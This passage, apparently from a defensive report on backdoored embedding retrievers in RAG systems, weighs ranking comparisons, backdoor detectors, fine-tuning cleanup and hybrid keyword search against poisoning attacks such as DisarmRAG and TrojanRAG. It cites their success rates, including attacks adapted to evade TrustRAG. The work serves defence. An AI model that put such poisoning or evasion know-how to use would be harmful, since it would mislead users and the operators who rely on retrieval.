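where Rₖ(q) is the set of k passages that the trusted model returns and R′ₖ(q) is the set from the new one. An overlap of 1 means that both models return the same passages, though perhaps in a different order.

Overlap alone can be misleading. In this invented example, k is 5:

| Query | Trusted model | New model | Overlap | Sharpest rise |
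|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the support email address? | A, B, C, D, E | X, A, B, C, D | 80% | X, from 8,400th to 1st |
| How long do I have to return an item? | F, G, H, I, J | G, F, H, K, L | 60% | L, from 9th to 5th |

The second query has the lower overlap, but its new passages were already close to the top five. In the first query's ranking, passage X has overtaken more than 8,000 others, so somebody should read it even though the higher overlap makes that query look more stable. Adopters should therefore sort the results by how far passages rose as well as by overlap.

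Testers can also count how many queries each passage newly appears for. Xu and colleagues didn't try this check, but in their experiments it would probably have ranked the page on Pavia Cathedral near the top, because the altered retrievers sometimes returned that page even without the trigger. The tester wouldn't have needed to know the trigger.

The comparison is least conclusive for fine-tuned variants, because legitimate training also changes rankings. Dai and colleagues retrained a retriever on Natural Questions with the earlier TrojanRAG attack. The share of correct passages in its top 100 rose by 2.28 percentage points on Natural Questions, but fell by 7.46 on HotpotQA and 7.00 on MS MARCO. Dai and colleagues point out that this pattern distinguishes the poisoned model from a clean one, but legitimate fine-tuning on Natural Questions could easily produce the same pattern. The adopter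 would still have to look at which passages rose and judge whether their higher ranking was justified.

If the attacker plants a passage after the adopter has finished testing, the new model has nothing suspicious to promote during the test. An adopter whose corpus accepts outside material should therefore keep the trusted model and repeat the comparison as the corpus grows, which means encoding every new document with both models.

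### Why a random sample misses a rare target

Suppose the alteration affects one query in 10,000, and the adopter compares the two models on 1,000 queries drawn independently at random. As with a rare trigger word, the chance that the sample includes at least one affected query is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

So the test would miss the alteration more than nine times out of ten, even if the tester could recognise any affected query they saw. A sample of 10,000 queries would include an affected query about 63% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 30,000 queries.

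A computer can easily compare 30,000 queries, and a busy service may collect that many in a few days, but people have to judge the results. If 2% of queries showed a sharp rise for innocent reasons, reviewers would have to find about three affected queries among about 600 harmless ones.

Choosing queries deliberately should work better when the attacker wants to change a particular answer. The adopter can list the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as requests for payment details, support addresses or drug doses, and have someone inspect every result, however rarely users ask them. But to detect an edit like that of Liu and colleagues, a tester has to use queries close to those on the attacker's list.

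The tester may not have to guess the exact wording of a target question. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite each target question in five ways, and the planted instruction still reached the top five results more than 99% of the time. The attack succeeded on 81% to 85% of the rewritten questions, depending on the collection, so rewording queries is a poor defense. This also suggests that the edit affects more queries than it was designed to.

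### Backdoor detectors

Some detectors look for signs of a hidden trigger without being given the trigger. Xu and colleagues tested seven of them on retrievers whose trigger was the word "author". Most were adapted from methods for models that sort inputs into categories, which a retriever doesn't do.

Xu and colleagues gave each detector 1,000 unmodified questions from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that each take several facts to answer. Thirty happened to contain the word "author". They then measured how well each detector's scores separated those 30 from the rest.

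Their measure starts from AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered question scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 50% is no better than a coin toss. Both 100% and 0% mean perfect separation, because a detector that always gives triggered questions the lower score distinguishes them just as well. Xu and colleagues therefore report the average distance from 50:

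Δ = (1/N) Σᵢ |AUROCᵢ − 50|,

where N is the number of runs. Δ goes from 0 for no separation to 50 for perfect separation. These are the results before any attempt at concealment:

| Detector | What it looks for | Δ, evidence-suppressing attack | Δ, page-promoting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Queries that stand out along the direction in which the vectors vary most | 46.53 | 40.39 |
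| TopK Instability | Results that change unusually much or little when a harmless word is added | 44.63 | 33.95 |
| Activation Clustering | A small, separate group of query vectors | 41.22 | 35.29 |
| PICCOLO | An input that moves the suspect model's vectors more than a clean model's | 39.99 | 26.72 |
| Neural Cleanse | The same, in separate runs | 38.23 | 24.98 |
| STRIP | Unusual results when halves of different queries are combined | 20.59 | 22.31 |
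| RAP | Unusual movement of the query vector when a harmless word is added | 11.35 | 6.33 |

The 46.53 for Spectral Signatures corresponds to an AUROC of about 96.5%, which is excellent separation. TopK Instability did nearly as well on the first attack and needs only the list of returned documents, so an adopter who can't see the model's vectors could still try it.

A detector can separate triggered questions from the rest well and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose it flags all 30 triggered questions and 5% of the 970 others. About 49 of the 79 flagged questions are false alarms, but a person could check all 79 in an afternoon. If only one question in 10,000 were triggered, the same detector would raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. Adopters also don't know in advance whether high or low scores are suspicious, and Δ doesn't reflect that difficulty.

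The test relies on triggered queries, which a real adopter may not have. If the trigger is "author", they probably will, since the word appears in ordinary questions. The researchers fitted several of the detectors to random sets of 128 unlabelled questions, which would contain about four with the word on average. Query logs from a library or bookshop should supply plenty. But if the trigger were "##", the logs might contain no triggered queries, and the detector would have nothing to separate. The same applies to a retriever altered for one particular question that nobody has asked yet.

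Xu and colleagues state that they measured separation between questions, not whether a given model is poisoned. Questions that mention an author tend to resemble one another, so a clean retriever might also place them somewhat apart from other questions. The main results don't include a clean retriever for comparison. An adopter therefore couldn't just run Spectral Signatures on a downloaded model and reject it if its score exceeded a known threshold.

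The researchers also found that trying to hide the alteration weakened most of the detectors. They did not tune the altered models to evade any particular detector, so an attacker who knew which one the adopter used might evade it more often.

The detectors that Li and colleagues tested on VenomRACG looked for the planted code in the corpus, not for the altered retriever. Activation Clustering found 55% to 75% of the planted snippets, depending on the trigger word, and Spectral Signatures found none. KillBadCode, which looks for unusual words in code, found 55% to 70%. But it flagged the same words in a clean corpus, so it had removed the planted snippets by accident.

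The results for Activation Clustering are also hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues report how many planted snippets it caught but not how many harmless ones it flagged. All the VenomRACG percentages are multiples of five, which suggests each is based on about 20 snippets.

Dai and colleagues looked for traces of poisoning in the weights. They compared statistics of the weight matrices in an edited Contriever with those of the official model and of an official fine-tuned version. They assumed the defender knew which layers to examine, but the statistics were still nearly identical for all three models, so this test couldn't distinguish poisoning from ordinary training. Comparing hashes would still distinguish the edited file from the official one.

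### Cleaning a suspect model

Xu and colleagues tested whether an adopter could erase a hidden trigger by further training on 27,500 harmless examples, with between 5 and 30 passes through the data. They also tried removing the smallest 30% of the weights in eligible layers before this training.

| Treatment | Questions | F1 without trigger | F1 with trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | HotpotQA | 55.51 | 25.46 | 30.05 |
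| Removing small weights, then fine-tuning | HotpotQA | 54.16 | 25.52 | 28.64 |
| Clean fine-tuning | TriviaQA | 70.62 | 47.50 | 23.12 |
| Removing small weights, then fine-tuning | TriviaQA | 71.74 | 47.64 | 24.10 |

The gap was still about 23 to 30 points after cleaning. On HotpotQA it had been 28.37 before, so the cleaning achieved nothing there. These are also the best results for the defender, because Xu and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on triggered questions.

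Many adopters fine-tune a downloaded model on their own documents anyway. They shouldn't assume that this makes it safe.

Xu and colleagues also adapted BPO, a 2026 cleaning method designed for image classifiers, and it left gaps of similar size. They leave developing a version that works for retrievers to future research. These methods may have failed partly because they are hard to adapt, and a defence designed for embedding models from the start might do better. It would need to be tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

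### Adding keyword search

An operator can also try to limit the harm from a poisoned retriever without detecting it. Many search systems combine a dense retriever with BM25, a formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. Nobody can poison BM25 by altering an embedding model. Dai and colleagues tested DisarmRAG on a system with the combined score

r = 0.3 · r_BM25 + 0.7 · r_dense.

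The attack still succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 94% without BM25, and the planted instruction reached the top five for every target question. The weights help explain why. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an instruction with a perfect dense score gets 0.7 even if it shares no words with the query. A legitimate passage with a perfect keyword score needs a dense score above 0.57 to beat it.

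With equal weights, the instruction would get only 0.5, and a legitimate passage with a perfect keyword score would outrank it with any dense score above zero. Dai and colleagues report only one set of weights, so weighting keywords more heavily might protect better. It could also make ordinary searches worse, and it wouldn't keep out false passages that repeat the user's question.

TrustRAG did better at first. It groups the retrieved passages and filters out suspicious ones before the language model answers, and it held the attack's success rate to 21.83%. But when the researchers adapted the planted instruction to TrustRAG, the average success rate rose to 71.67%. A defence may therefore offer much less protection once attackers know about it.

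A second model that re-ranks the retrieved passages might also lower the ranking of a planted instruction. Dai and colleagues accept that this could help if the adopter has verified the re-ranker independently, but they didn't test a complete system. The re-ranker would need the same checks as the retriever, because somebody could alter it too.

### Checks against the three routes

Most of these checks work only if the operator wants to find the alteration, so they fail when a shopping platform poisons its own retriever. The platform might use the ranking comparison to confirm that its own products rank higher.

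An outside auditor with legal access could use the same tools to check the platform, by recording the retriever's hash during an inspection and comparing its rankings with those of an earlier version.

| Check | Altered copy from a model hub | Tampered update | Platform alters its own retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Catches a copy posing as the official model, but not a stranger's signed variant | Catches changes after signing, unless the attacker can sign as the publisher | Fails, because the operator signs the altered model |
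| Hash or fixed revision | Confirms which file the adopter chose, even if it is poisoned | Blocks later changes until the adopter accepts a new version | Fails, because the operator approved the file |
| Build record | May reveal unexpected data or training, if the record is honest | May reveal an unexpected step, unless the attacker controls the build | Fails as a control, but may give investigators evidence |
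| Code scan | Misses altered weights | Misses altered weights | Misses altered weights |
| Ranking comparison | Can catch changes on the queries tested, though honest fine-tuning complicates it | Can catch changes on the queries tested, with the old version as a reference | Fails unless an outsider runs it on the model in use |
| Backdoor detector | May help if the test includes triggered queries | May help if the test includes triggered queries | Fails unless an outsider has access, and nobody has tested it on brand favouritism in the studies above |
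| Cleaning by fine-tuning | Left the trigger working in Xu and colleagues' tests | Likely to have the same weakness | Fails, because the operator wants to keep the change |
| Added keyword search | Barely reduced DisarmRAG's success | Likely to have the same weakness | Fails, because the operator sets the weights |
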